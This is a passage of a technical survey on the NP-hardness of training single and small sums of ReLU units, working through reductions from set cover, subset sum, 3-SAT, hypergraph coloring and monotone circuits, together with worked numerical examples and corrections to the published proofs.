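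The row with three weights of −½ shows the effect of the cap. Every element belongs to two subsets, so each element sample has the sum 1 − ½ − ½ = 0 and holds exactly. These weights describe a fractional cover, in which each subset counts for some amount between 0 and 1, and the amounts of the subsets containing any given element must add up to at least 1. Counting each of the three subsets as half gives a total size of 1.5, which is smaller than any true cover.

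Linear programming can find the smallest fractional cover in polynomial time. If the error on the subset samples grew in proportion to the size of the weights, training would amount to this easy problem, and the best solution would be the three weights of −½. A squared error without the cap would favor them even more strongly, because their total error would be ¾, compared with 2 for two weights of −1. With the cap, a weight of −½ produces the same error as a weight of −1, namely γ². The three half subsets then have a total error of 3γ², so the two whole subsets are better, with a total of 2γ².

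The three halves are still a local minimum. The unit is inactive on all three subset samples and stays inactive under small changes to the weights, so no nearby weights bring the error below 3γ². The gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops if it reaches this point.

The same holds for the weights built from any cover, even one that includes unnecessary subsets. In the earlier example with the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, a greedy choice uses all three. Setting all three weights to −1 gives a local minimum with error 3γ², although the first two subsets alone would give 2γ². Removing the unnecessary subset means raising its weight from −1 almost to zero, and the error does not change until the weight passes −γ.

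### The 2018 proof and the later version

Manurangsi and Reichman's original data set contains t + 1 copies of the sample [wᵧ]+ = γ. They use the copies to show that wᵧ cannot be negative. If it were, the unit would output zero on every copy, and the error would be at least (t + 1)γ², which exceeds the target.

Goel and colleagues include this sample only once, so a negative wᵧ adds only γ² to the error, which the target may allow. The proof still holds in that case, because the selection rule vᵢ < −wᵧ then has a positive threshold. Any subset the rule leaves out therefore has a positive weight, which raises the sums in the element samples, and a missed element would violate its sample by even more than before. The counting step does not depend on the sign of wᵧ either, because every selected subset still has wᵧ + vᵢ < 0 and adds γ² to the error.

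The later text also mistakenly describes the coordinates for subsets as −1, while the formulas next to it have +1. The formulas fit the rest of the proof, where chosen subsets have weight −1. The reduction would still work if these coordinates were consistently −1, but chosen subsets would then need weight +1. The theorem allows inputs made of −1, 0 and 1, and the formulas show that 0 and 1 are enough.

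### The output sign and the bias

Both versions take the coefficient in front of the unit to be +1. Allowing either sign makes no difference, because with −1 the output is never positive, so the sample with label 1 has a loss of at least 1, already far above the target.

Manurangsi and Reichman have proved that training is hard when the bias is fixed at zero. An algorithm that can choose the bias might find a lower error on the same data, so the proof does not automatically extend to that case. Treating the bias as one more weight, as before, turns a problem with a bias into one without, but extending the proof requires the opposite conversion.

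It cannot, because every input in the reduction has a 1 in exactly one of the two coordinates reserved for constants. An element sample and the sample for the constant 1 both involve w₁, while a subset sample and the sample for γ both involve wᵧ. Suppose some solution has a bias b. Replace w₁ by w₁ + b and wᵧ by wᵧ + b, and set the bias to zero. The unit's output on every sample stays the same, and so does the error. The lowest error with a free bias is therefore the lowest error without one, and the rest of the proof applies unchanged. (The appendix prints the replacement with minus signs. Given the paper's own definition of a unit as [w·x + b]+, they should be plus signs.)

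### Why the data cannot be realizable

No single ReLU can fit these samples exactly. Fitting the samples for the constants exactly requires w₁ = 1 and wᵧ = γ. The subset samples then require γ + vᵢ = γ, so every vᵢ is zero. The unit therefore outputs 1 on every element sample, but those samples are labeled 0.

Goel and colleagues point out that a hardness proof for one ReLU has to use a positive target error, because linear programming finds an exact fit in polynomial time whenever one exists. If a reduction turned every yes instance of set cover into data that one ReLU fits exactly, and every no instance into data that no ReLU fits, linear programming would solve set cover in polynomial time and P would equal NP. The target error in this proof is also very small, which limits what the result shows about algorithms that may miss the best error by a fixed amount.

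### Small changes to the inputs

The inputs in the reduction contain exact zeros and, unlike most real data sets, are not in general position. Matena and Raffel ask whether the hardness depends on this. They show that the least error can jump as the inputs move, so one cannot assume that nudging the encoded samples into general position keeps the hardness, as one could if the error always changed gradually.

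Their example uses the same cap as the reduction. We pick one subset T and add a tiny number ε to T's coordinate in every element sample. We then set the weight of T to −1/ε and all other subset weights to zero. For an element outside T, the sum is 1 − ε · (1/ε) = 0, so its sample holds. For an element inside T, the sum is even lower, so its sample also holds. Only the subset sample for T is violated, so the total error is γ² regardless of how many subsets a true cover needs.

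In the triangle, ε = 0.001 and a weight of −1,000 on {1, 2} reduce the error from 2γ² to γ². With the perturbed data, the answer for t = 1 is then yes, when it should be no. A smaller ε requires a larger weight, but the training error does not penalize large weights.

Matena and Raffel repair the reduction by moving the inputs in the other direction. They subtract a random amount, drawn from an interval of positive numbers below 1/(2d), from every coordinate of each element sample, which puts the data in general position with probability 1. Given a cover, they use weights of −2 instead of −1. The sum for each element is then at most 1 − 2 = −1 before the perturbation, and the perturbation adds less than 1. The unit therefore remains inactive, and the total error is still tγ².

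The printed proof argues only from a cover to weights. The converse also holds if every element belongs to some subset, and bounds like those in the original proof establish it. Because the perturbation is negative, a very large negative weight on one subset raises the sums for elements outside it, so the trick with −1,000 no longer works. Large positive weights could lower those sums, but the subset samples allow them only if wᵧ is about equally far below zero. Every subset containing a missed element then also has a large positive weight, which outweighs the perturbation. Training one ReLU is therefore NP-hard even on data in general position, although the samples still encode a set cover instance and need not resemble ordinary data in other ways.

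### An independent proof from subset sum

A second proof from the same year starts from a different problem, subset sum. It appears in Dey, Wang and Xie (2019), *An Approximation Algorithm for training One-Node ReLU Neural Network*, a revision of their 2018 preprint. In their version of subset sum, the input is a list of non-negative integers, and the question is whether some of them add up to exactly half the total.

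The reduction first restates subset sum with plus and minus signs. Given d integers a₁, …, a_d with total A, are there signs wᵢ = ±1 such that Σ aᵢwᵢ = A/2? Appending an integer equal to the sum S of the others converts an ordinary subset sum instance to this form. The new total is 2S, so the signed sum must equal S. The appended integer must have a plus sign, since otherwise the signed sum would be zero or less. The other signed integers must then sum to zero, so they split into two groups with equal sums.

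The training data for the signed version have one input coordinate for each integer, and the unit has a free bias b. Write a for the vector of the integers and eᵢ for the input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. There are 2d + 3 samples:

- for each i, the inputs eᵢ and −eᵢ, both with label 1;
- the input a with label A/2, and the input 2a with label A;
- the zero input with label −10d.

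The target error is θ = d + 100d².

Each pair eᵢ and −eᵢ encodes a binary choice in the weight wᵢ. With b = 0, the unit can be active on only one of the two inputs, so the other adds 1 to the error. The error for the pair is (|wᵢ| − 1)² + 1, which reaches its minimum of 1 when wᵢ is 1 or −1. The total error over all d pairs is therefore at least d, and it equals d only if every weight is 1 or −1.

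The inputs a and 2a constrain the sum a·w. Their labels are positive, so an exact fit requires the unit to be active on both, which gives a·w + b = A/2 and 2a·w + b = A. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a·w = A/2, so b = 0.

The zero input keeps the bias from being positive. The output there is [b]+, and since the label is −10d, the error is ([b]+ + 10d)². This is 100d² when b ≤ 0 and more when b is positive. Without this sample, a positive bias could make the switches cheaper. With b = 1 and wᵢ = 0, for example, the unit fits both inputs of a pair exactly. But a bias reduces the cost of the pairs only if it is above about 0.29, and it can save at most d in total. A bias that large adds more than 5d to the error on the zero input. (The paper's list of samples gives this label as 10d, without the minus sign. The error function printed just before it has the correct sign,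 and the proof depends on it.)

The total error therefore equals θ only if b = 0, every weight is 1 or −1, and the signed sum is exactly A/2. Otherwise it is higher. For example, the integers 1, 2 and 3 split into 1 + 2 = 3. Appending their sum gives a = (1, 2, 3, 6) with A = 12 and d = 4, so there are eleven samples and θ = 4 + 1,600 = 1,604. The weights (1, 1, −1, 1) with zero bias give a·w = 6 and 2a·w = 12, which match both labels. The four pairs contribute 4 to the error and the zero input contributes 40² = 1,600, so the total equals θ.

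Dey and colleagues' subset sum proof includes the bias from the start, but the set cover proof gives a stronger result because it doesn't need large numbers. Subset sum is hard only if the integers are very large, because a standard dynamic-programming method solves it in time polynomial in their sum. Dey and colleagues' hard data sets therefore contain numbers with many digits, while the set cover reduction uses inputs of 0 and 1 and labels with few digits.

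The subset sum reduction also produces only a small difference in error between yes and no instances. If the integers above were 1, 2 and 4, no equal split would exist, but the same signs would miss the target sum by only 1. The errors on the inputs a and 2a would then be 1 and 4, bringing the total to 1,609, compared with a target of 1,604. An algorithm that came within one percent of the best error might not distinguish the two cases. In the set cover reduction, needing three subsets instead of two raises the error by half.

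## 2018 to 2021: Two or more ReLUs and data that can be fitted perfectly

For one ReLU, linear programming can determine whether zero error is possible, because the labels show which samples activate the unit. With two ReLUs, a positive label shows that at least one unit is active, but not which one. Manurangsi and Reichman proved in 2018 that this ambiguity makes it NP-hard to decide whether two ReLUs can fit a data set exactly.

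Deciding whether zero error is possible is also in NP. If an exact fit exists, the signs of its output weights and its activation pattern form a short certificate, because a linear program can use them to find the weights. The problem is therefore NP-complete.

### Encoding 3-SAT

The reduction starts from 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which every clause has three literals. For a formula with N variables X₁, …, X_N and M clauses, the inputs have d = N + 1 coordinates, one for each variable and one for a constant. Both units have coefficient +1 and no bias. The first unit has weights w₁, …, w_N and v, and the second has weights w′₁, …, w′_N and v′, where v and v′ multiply the constant coordinate.

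There are n = 2N + M + 1 samples, which correspond to these equations:

- one sample for the constant: [v]+ + [v′]+ = 4;
- for each variable, a pair of samples: [wᵢ]+ + [w′ᵢ]+ = 1 and [−wᵢ]+ + [−w′ᵢ]+ = 1;
- for each clause, a sample with label 0, whose input has −1 in the constant's coordinate, −1 for each variable that appears unnegated, and +1 for each negated variable.

The pair of equations for each variable Xᵢ forces one unit to have weight 1 and the other to have weight −1. Since [z]+ − [−z]+ = z, subtracting the second equation from the first gives wᵢ + w′ᵢ = 0. The first equation then becomes |wᵢ| = 1. If a weight of 1 means that Xᵢ is true and −1 means that it is false, the two units encode opposite assignments.

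For a given clause, let s be the number of true literals minus the number of false ones under the first unit's assignment, so s is −3, −1, 1 or 3. The weighted sums on the clause sample are −v − s for the first unit and −v′ + s for the second. The label is 0, so neither sum can be positive.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the first unit can encode it, with v = 1 and v′ = 3. Every clause has a true literal, so s is at least −1 and the first sum is at most 0. The second sum is at most −3 + 3 = 0. The two units therefore fit every sample.

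Conversely, suppose two units fit every sample. The constants v and v′ cannot both exceed 2, because the constant's sample has label 4. If v ≤ 2, a clause with three false literals would give the first unit a sum of at least −2 + 3 = 1, and the units would not fit that clause's sample. So the first unit's assignment satisfies the formula. If v′ ≤ 2 instead, the second unit's assignment satisfies it.

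The pairs force the second unit to hold the opposite assignment, which need not satisfy the formula. The uneven split of the constant gives that unit a 3, which exempts it from every clause. The label must be smaller than 6, because otherwise both units could have a constant of 3 and the clause samples would exclude nothing.

### One clause in numbers

The clause "X₁ or not-X₂ or X₃" becomes the input (−1, 1, −1, −1) with label 0. In a formula on three variables, its equation is

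[−w₁ + w₂ − w₃ − v]+ + [−w′₁ + w′₂ − w′₃ − v′]+ = 0.

With v = 1 and v′ = 3, four of the eight assignments give these values:

| X₁, X₂, X₃ | True literals | First unit's sum | Second unit's sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false | 0 | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| true, true, false | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| true, false, false | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| true, false, true | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The other four assignments have one or two true literals and also give an output of 0. Only the assignment that makes the clause false violates the sample.

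Swapping the constants, so that v = 3 and v′ = 1, makes the first row fit too, with sums of 0 and −4. This does not invalidate the reduction, because the second unit now has the smaller constant, and its assignment (true, false, true) satisfies the clause.

This one clause gives eight samples in four dimensions. Three variables allow eight different clauses, each of which rules out one assignment. A formula that contains all eight is unsatisfiable and gives 15 samples that no two such ReLUs can fit.

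### Free signs and biases

Manurangsi and Reichman point out that the result also holds when the algorithm may choose the signs of the coefficients. If one coefficient were −1, the other unit would have to produce the positive labels on both samples of a pair, which is impossible because their inputs are opposite and a unit without a bias cannot be active on both.

Free biases are a bigger problem for the reduction. If z is the constant's coordinate, the single unit [3z + 1]+ outputs 4 on the constant's sample, 1 on every variable sample and 0 on every clause sample, so it fits the data regardless of the formula.

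Three more samples rule this out: the zero input with label 0, and the inputs 2e₁ and −2e₁ with label 2, where e₁ has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. If both coefficients are positive, the zero input forces both biases to be zero or less. No unit can then be active on both e₁ and −e₁, so each unit is active on one of them. The unit active on e₁, with weight w and bias b, must satisfy w + b = 1 and 2w + b = 2, which gives b = 0. The same argument applies to the other unit. A negative coefficient is still impossible. The positive unit would have to be active on both e₁ and −e₁, and therefore linear between them. Subtracting the other unit would make the output concave there, but the labels 1, 0 and 1 at −e₁, 0 and e₁ are not concave.

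### An independent proof for two ReLUs

Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff (2018) independently proved the same hardness in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*. Their samples have only the labels 0 and 1, and the same pairs force the weights to 1 and −1. They deal with the opposite assignment differently, by starting from Megiddo's formulas, which have six literals per clause and stay true when every variable changes its value. Both units' assignments then satisfy the formula, so both units can have the same constant.

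Producing equal constants takes two extra coordinates. For each one, two samples with label 1, the unit vector and −2 times that vector, force the two units to have weights 1 and −½ in some order. One more sample, with a 1 in both coordinates and label 1, forces the order to differ between the coordinates, because a unit with weight 1 in both would output 2. Each unit's two weights therefore add up to ½.

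A clause sample has −10 in both extra coordinates, which contributes −5 to each unit's sum. Six false literals contribute 6, for a total of 1, which violates the label 0. With at least one true literal, the contribution is at most 4 and the sum is negative. (The paper's definition of a reversible formula asks only that the formula and its version with every literal negated be both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable. Every formula meets that condition. The proof needs Megiddo's stronger one.)

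Bakshi and colleagues also identified a case in which an exact fit is easier to find. For a network with several outputs, the labels form a matrix with one row per output and one column for each of the n samples. When the rank of this matrix equals the number of hidden units, k, their algorithm finds an exact fit in time n^O(k), up to polynomial factors, even in high dimension. Each hidden unit's outputs on the samples are then a linear combination of the matrix's rows. The vectors in this k-dimensional row space have at most about nᵏ different patterns of positive entries, so the algorithm can list the possible activation patterns and test each with linear programs. The method does not help with two hidden units and one output, because the label matrix then has rank at most 1.

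### When the output is also a ReLU

Boob and colleagues studied a slightly different network, in which a third ReLU takes the sum of two hidden ReLUs and a constant as its input. They proved that deciding whether this network can fit data exactly is NP-hard. Their proof is a reduction from Megiddo's separability problem, the problem of deciding whether the intersection of two half-spaces can contain every point of a set P and no point of a set Q.

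The reduction gives the points of P the label 1 and the points of Q the label 0, after shifting the coordinates so that the origin belongs to P. Suppose the hyperplanes exist. After scaling, P lies where u₁·x + ½ and u₂·x + ½ are both positive. The network

(1/η)[η − [−u₁·x − ½]+ − [−u₂·x − ½]+]+

then outputs 1 on P, because both hidden units are inactive there. On each point of Q at least one hidden unit is active, and if η is small enough, that unit's output exceeds η and the network outputs 0.

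The converse is harder, because a network might fit the data without corresponding to two separating hyperplanes. Boob and colleagues first show that in an exact fit, the signed sum of the two hidden units must take a single value on all points with label 1 and lie strictly to one side of that value on all points with label 0. They then add two coordinates and twelve samples that differ only in those coordinates. Four of the samples, (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), have label 1. The other eight have a −1 in one coordinate, such as (−1, 0) and (3, −1), and have label 0.

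A long case analysis shows that these samples can be fitted only if both hidden units have the same sign and are inactive on the four points with label 1, so the common value of the sum is zero. Two units with the same sign cannot cancel, so both are inactive on all of P, while at least one is active on each point of Q. Their boundaries are the hyperplanes required by the separability problem.

### Why neither result implies the other

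The output ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so a label of 0 requires only that the sum be at most zero, whereas a plain sum without the output ReLU would have to equal zero. For example, the network [1 − [x]+ − [−x]+]+ fits the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. No plain sum of two ReLUs fits them, because its graph bends at most twice, and these labels require it to bend upward, then downward, then upward again.

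The twelve added samples have the same effect. No plain sum of two ReLUs fits all twelve and the origin, so the answer for a plain sum would be no for every instance of the separability problem, even when the hyperplanes exist.

The 3-SAT samples have the opposite flaw, because one network fits them for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones. With z again as the constant's coordinate, that network is [1 + [3z]+ − [−z]+]+, which outputs 4, 1 and 0 on the three kinds of sample.

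In 2018 Manurangsi and Reichman wrote that their theorem immediately implies the hardness of training Boob and colleagues' network. This is correct if no unit has a bias, because the pairs of samples then rule out negative coefficients, so the sum is never negative and the output ReLU changes nothing. But the output unit in Boob and colleagues' network has a bias, and the example above uses it. Goel and colleagues, whose paper incorporated the 2018 one, state that neither result implies the other.

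### From two units to k: coloring a hypergraph

All three proofs are for two hidden units. Manurangsi and Reichman describe Boob and colleagues' theorem as also covering more than two units, but Boob and colleagues list that case as an open question. With more units, the 3-SAT pairs no longer force the weights to be 1 and −1. For example, three units could have the weights ½, ½ and −1.

Goel and colleagues proved hardness for every fixed k ≥ 2 by reduction from hypergraph k-coloring. A hypergraph is a set of vertices together with a list of hyperedges, each a set of two or more vertices. A proper k-coloring gives each vertex one of k colors so that no hyperedge has only one color. Deciding whether such a coloring exists is NP-hard for every k ≥ 2, even if no hyperedge has more than three vertices. For k = 2, this is the set splitting problem that Blum and Rivest used for threshold units.

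The first step assumes that all k coefficients are +1 and that there are no biases. Each vertex has its own input coordinate, and each unit stands for a color. The samples are:

- for each vertex, the input with a 1 in that vertex's coordinate and zeros elsewhere, with label 1;
- for each hyperedge, the input with a 1 for each of its vertices and zeros elsewhere, with label 0.

Suppose a proper k-coloring exists, and let t be the size of the largest hyperedge. Give each vertex weight 1 in the unit for its own color and weight −t in the others. Exactly one unit is active on each vertex sample, and it outputs 1. On a hyperedge sample, every unit has at least one weight of −t, because the hyperedge contains a vertex of some other color. The remaining weights sum to at most t − 1, so the total is negative and every unit outputs 0.

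Conversely, if k units fit the samples, each vertex has a positive weight in at least one unit, since its label is 1. One such unit determines the vertex's color. If all the vertices of some hyperedge had the same color, their weights in that unit would all be positive, so the unit's output on the hyperedge sample would be positive too. No other unit could cancel this output, because all the coefficients are positive, so the network would not fit the sample's label of 0.

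In the earlier example, the set {1, 2, 3} with the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3} gives five samples. The inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have label 1, and (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) have label 0. Giving 1 and 3 one color and 2 the other yields two ReLUs with weights (1, −2, 1) and (−2, 1, −2), whose sum fits all five samples. Adding the subset {1, 3} makes a proper 2-coloring impossible, so no sum of two ReLUs fits the resulting six samples.

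Unrestricted biases would again break the reduction, because the unit [2 − Σxᵢ]+ outputs 1 on every vertex sample and 0 on every hyperedge sample. Adding the zero input with label 0 prevents this by forcing every bias to be zero or less. The units' positive sums on the vertices of a one-color hyperedge then still add up to a positive output on the hyperedge.

Goel and colleagues attribute this reduction to Vu (1998), in *On the infeasibility of training neural networks with small mean-squared error*. The conference version, *On the infeasibility of training neural networks with small squared errors*, covers threshold and sigmoid units, also with positive coefficients, rather than ReLUs. In it, Vu uses 2-coloring for two units, and for larger networks he adds special samples that largely fix the behavior of all but two units, which reduces the problem to the two-unit case. Goel and colleagues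 instead use k-coloring for k units, which later gave them a stronger bound on the running time of approximate training.

### Samples that force positive coefficients

If coefficients may be negative, the second half of the coloring argument fails, because a unit with coefficient −1 can cancel a positive output on a one-color hyperedge. Goel and colleagues therefore add samples that no network with a negative coefficient can fit.

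For two units, one pair of opposite inputs with label 1 is enough, for the same reason as with the 3-SAT pairs. Goel and colleagues note that Bakshi and colleagues used the same technique.

With three or more units, two positive units can take one of these inputs each, and a negative unit can stay inactive, so the two samples no longer exclude it. The general construction uses k new coordinates and labels every new input x with

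g(x) = [x₁]+ + … + [x_k]+.

A sum of k ReLUs with positive coefficients can produce these labels. There are 2ᵏ ways to choose a sign for each coordinate. For every choice except all minuses, the construction places a tight cluster of k·2ᵏ inputs around a point with those signs. Any k inputs in a cluster are linearly independent. For k = 3, this makes seven clusters of 24 inputs each.

Suppose a network with at least one negative coefficient fits all these samples. The proof that this is impossible counts activation patterns, of which k units have at most 2ᵏ:

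1. Each cluster contains k·2ᵏ inputs, so at least k of them have the same pattern. Assign that pattern to the cluster.
2. Two patterns cannot occur. If no unit is active, the output is 0, and if only a unit with a negative coefficient is active, the output is negative. All the labels are positive.
3. That leaves at most 2ᵏ − 2 patterns for 2ᵏ − 1 clusters, so two clusters have the same pattern.
4. On inputs with the same pattern, the network is a single linear function. Within a cluster, g is also linear, because it adds up the coordinates that are positive there. Two linear functions that agree on k linearly independent inputs are identical, so the network's function would have to equal g's formula for both clusters. But the two clusters have different positive coordinates, and so different formulas.

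Goel and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which a negative coefficient causes at least some fixed positive error that depends only on k. (Their proof puts the coefficient vectors of the two formulas at least 2 apart, when the distance can be as small as 1. The error bound has enough slack to absorb the difference.)

The full data set combines the coloring samples, which have zeros in the k new coordinates, with the new samples, which have zeros in the vertex coordinates, so a network can fit each group with separate weights. The new samples force all the coefficients to be positive, and the coloring samples can then be fitted only if a proper k-coloring exists. Deciding whether zero error is possible is therefore NP-hard for every fixed k ≥ 2. Building the clusters takes time 2^O(k), so the proof also works if k grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input size.

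The dimension of these data sets grows with the number of vertices, so it remained open whether zero error is also hard to detect in a fixed low dimension. Froese and Hertrich answered this question in 2023.

### No approximation within any factor

Hardness at zero error also rules out a common way around NP-hardness, which is to accept an error within a given factor of the minimum. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always found weights whose error was at most 1,000 times the minimum. On data that k ReLUs can fit exactly, the minimum is zero, so the algorithm would have to find an exact fit. On any other data, its error would be positive. Checking whether its error is zero would therefore decide whether an exact fit exists.

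By the same argument, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for k ≥ 2 can approximate the smallest training error within any factor, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the data.

Allowing for rounding error does not make the problem easy. Goel and colleagues show that if a hypergraph with N vertices and M hyperedges of at most three vertices has no proper k-coloring, then every sum of k ReLUs has an average squared error of at least 1/(24,300k²NM) on a scaled version of the coloring samples. An algorithm could therefore miss zero error by less than this amount and still reveal whether a proper k-coloring exists. But this threshold shrinks as the hypergraph grows, so the argument leaves open how hard it is to come within a fixed additive amount ε of the minimum.

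Nor does it apply to a single ReLU, for which zero error is easy to detect.

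## 2018 to 2021: Approximating the smallest error within a factor

In 2018 Manurangsi and Reichman proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find weights that bring a single ReLU's error within any constant factor, such as two, of the smallest possible error.

### From covers to errors

The set cover reduction already gives a weaker form of this result. The smallest error on its data is t\*γ², where t\* is the size of the smallest cover. Suppose an algorithm always finds weights whose error is within a factor ρ of the smallest, so at most ρt\*γ². The conversion from weights to a cover works for any error up to Mγ², where M is the number of subsets. If ρt\* is at most M, the conversion produces a cover of at most ρt\* subsets. If ρt\* is larger than M, taking all M subsets gives a cover of fewer than ρt\* subsets. Either way, this approximates set cover within a factor ρ.

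For some constant c > 0, it is NP-hard to find a cover within a factor c·ln|U| of the smallest. Training one ReLU is therefore NP-hard to approximate within a factor proportional to log(nd), for n samples in d dimensions. Set cover cannot give a much stronger bound, because the greedy algorithm always finds a cover at most ln|U| + 1 times as large as the smallest. Manurangsi and Reichman therefore used a problem that is harder to approximate.

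### Monotone circuits

A monotone circuit computes one true-or-false output from several true-or-false inputs, using only AND and OR gates. Its wires are the circuit's inputs and the gates' outputs. The number of wires is |C|, and the depth ℓ is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. The minimum monotone circuit satisfiability problem is to make the output true with as few true inputs as possible.

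Set cover is a special case of depth 2. Each subset becomes an input, each element becomes an OR gate over the subsets that contain it, and one AND gate combines all the OR gates. With depth 3, the problem is NP-hard to approximate within a factor |C|^(1/(log log |C|)^O(1)). Manurangsi and Reichman's reduction carries this over to one ReLU, where the factor becomes

(nd)^(1/(log log(nd))^O(1)).

This factor grows faster than any fixed power of log(nd) but more slowly than any fixed power of nd, so complexity theorists call it almost polynomial. The constant hidden in O(1) is unspecified, so we can't use the formula to calculate the factor for a particular data set.

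### One weight per wire

The reduction uses d = |C| + 1 weights: a weight wⱼ for each wire j and a weight wᵧ for the constant γ = 1/(10|C|)^(ℓ+1). In the intended solution, a true wire has weight 1 and a false wire has weight 0. (In the set cover reduction, a chosen subset had weight −1.) The samples correspond to these equations:

- for the constant: [wᵧ]+ = γ;
- for each input wire i: [wᵧ − wᵢ]+ = γ;
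- for each OR gate with output j: [wⱼ − Σ wᵢ]+ = 0, where the sum runs over the gate's inputs;
- for each AND gate with output j: [wⱼ − wᵢ]+ = 0, one equation for each input i of the gate;
- for the circuit's output wire o: [w_o]+ = 1.

An OR gate's output can have weight 1 only if its inputs' weights add up to at least 1, and an AND gate's output only if every input has weight at least 1. (The theorem in Goel and colleagues' version says that the inputs contain only zeros and ones, but these samples also contain −1.)

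If an assignment with t true inputs satisfies the circuit, the intended weights fit every sample except those for the true inputs. Each true input adds γ² to the error, as each chosen subset in a cover does, for a total of tγ².

For the converse, take any weights with total error δ < |C|γ², and call an input wire true if its weight is at least wᵧ. These inputs determine whether every other wire is true or false. Since no single sample has an error above δ, no output differs from its label by more than √δ. The proof uses this to show that false wires have small weights. Define the height of an input wire as 0, and the height of a gate's output as one more than the greatest height among the gate's inputs. Then a false wire at height h has weight at most

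(2|C|)^h · (γ + √δ).

The proof is by induction on the height:

1. A false input has weight below wᵧ, and the sample for the constant keeps wᵧ at or below γ + √δ.
2. If an OR gate's output is false, so are all its inputs. The output's weight exceeds the sum of their weights by at most √δ. There are at most |C| inputs, each obeying the bound for height h − 1, so their sum is at most half the bound for height h. The other half is more than enough for √δ.
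3. If an AND gate's output is false, at least one input is false too. The output's weight exceeds that input's weight by at most √δ, which again keeps it within the bound.

If the circuit's output were false, its weight would be at most (2|C|)^ℓ · (1 + √|C|)γ, which is less than 0.1. The output's sample has label 1, so its error alone would be at least 0.81, far more than δ. The chosen inputs therefore satisfy the circuit. Each true input has weight at least wᵧ, which adds γ² to the error, so at most δ/γ² inputs can be true.

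The smallest training error is therefore exactly γ² times the smallest number of true inputs, so an approximation factor for one problem also applies to the other. The label γ has to shrink as the depth grows because small violations can add up from gate to gate.

### The circuit "(a or b) and c"

This circuit has five wires: the inputs a, b and c, the OR gate's output g, and the AND gate's output o. Its depth is 2, so γ = 1/50³ = 1/125,000. The reduction produces eight samples in six dimensions:

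- [wᵧ]+ = γ;
- [wᵧ − w_a]+ = γ, [wᵧ − w_b]+ = γ and [wᵧ − w_c]+ = γ;
- [w_g − w_a − w_b]+ = 0;
- [w_o − w_g]+ = 0 and [w_o − w_c]+ = 0;
- [w_o]+ = 1.

With wᵧ = γ, different weights for the wires give these errors:

| Weights of a, b, c | Weight of g | Weight of o | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅓ + γ² |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ + 2γ² |
| ½, ½, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3γ² |
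| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2γ² |

The smallest error is 2γ², or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the circuit requires c and either a or b to be true. In the second row, a and b are both false. The weights reduce the error by spreading the violation over three samples, but it is still billions of times the minimum. The fourth row splits the OR gate's requirement between a and b, but each half adds a full γ² to the error.

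The induction shows why no weights can bring the error below 2γ². If they did, √δ would be less than 1.42γ, and a false input would have weight less than 2.42γ. If a and b were both false, w_g would be below 6.3γ and w_o below 7.8γ, or about 0.00006, but w_o must be 1.

### Where the factor comes from

The hardness of the circuit problem rests on probabilistically checkable proofs, which a randomized verifier can check by reading only D symbols. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true statement, and accepts a purported proof of a false one with probability at most s. A known conversion turns such a verifier into a circuit of depth 3. The number of true inputs the circuit needs differs between true and false statements by a factor of about (1/s)^(1/D)/D.

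The version of the theorem that Manurangsi and Reichman use, also stated in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026), has s = 1/poly(N) and D = (log log N)^O(1) for statements of length N. The exponent 1/D keeps the factor just short of polynomial. If a constant number of symbols from an alphabet of polynomial size were enough for the same s, the factor for one ReLU would be a fixed power of nd. The existence of such proofs is the sliding scale conjecture, which *SVPₚ is Deterministically NP-Hard for all p > 2* (November 2025), a paper on lattice problems, still had to assume.

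### An algorithm that sorts the labels

For any fixed whole number r, Dey and colleagues' algorithm trains one ReLU on n samples to within a factor n/r of the smallest error by solving about nʳ convex programs. Only samples with positive labels make the error non-convex, so the algorithm tries activation patterns for those alone. It first sorts them by label, because leaving a sample inactive adds the square of its label to the error, and the best unit is therefore more likely to be inactive on small labels than on large ones.

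With r = 1, the algorithm tries every initial segment of the sorted list as the inactive group. With larger r, it also adds up to r − 1 samples from further along the list, in every possible way. For each guess it minimises a convex function that is never below the true error:

- a sample in the active group costs (w·x + b − y)²;
- a sample in the inactive group costs y² while w·x + b ≤ 2y, and (w·x + b − y)² beyond that;
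- a sample with a label of zero or less costs its true error.

To see why the factor is n/r, suppose the best unit is inactive on at least r samples with positive labels, and let y be the r-th largest of those labels. The smallest error is then at least ry². One of the guesses includes the sample with label y, the r − 1 of these samples ranked above it, and everything ranked below it in the sorted list. This group contains every positive-label sample on which the best unit is inactive, and at most n − r others. Each of the others adds at most y² to the objective value at the best unit's weights. The algorithm's error is therefore at most the smallest error plus (n − r)y², which is at most n/r times the smallest error. If the best unit is inactive on fewer than r positive-label samples, one guess matches its pattern exactly.

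On realizable data the smallest error is zero, so the algorithm finds an exact fit. On other data the guarantee is weak. For 1,000 samples, raising r from 1 to 2 lowers the factor from 1,000 to 500 but raises the number of convex programs from about 1,000 to about 500,000. In the set cover data, all the subset samples have the same label γ, so sorting doesn't help choose which of them to leave inactive. Dey and colleagues left open the large gap between n/r and the almost-polynomial lower bound.

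The guarantee improves if the labels come from a true ReLU plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Under mild conditions on the inputs, as n grows, the factor is at most

3/2 + (2 + 2Δ²)/(σ√(2π)),

where Δ² is the variance of the true unit's weighted sum. A single convex program, which treats every positive label as active, is enough to achieve this. With Δ = 1, the bound is about 3.1 for σ = 1 and about 17.5 for σ = 0.1. It grows without limit as the noise vanishes, although the error itself then tends to zero.

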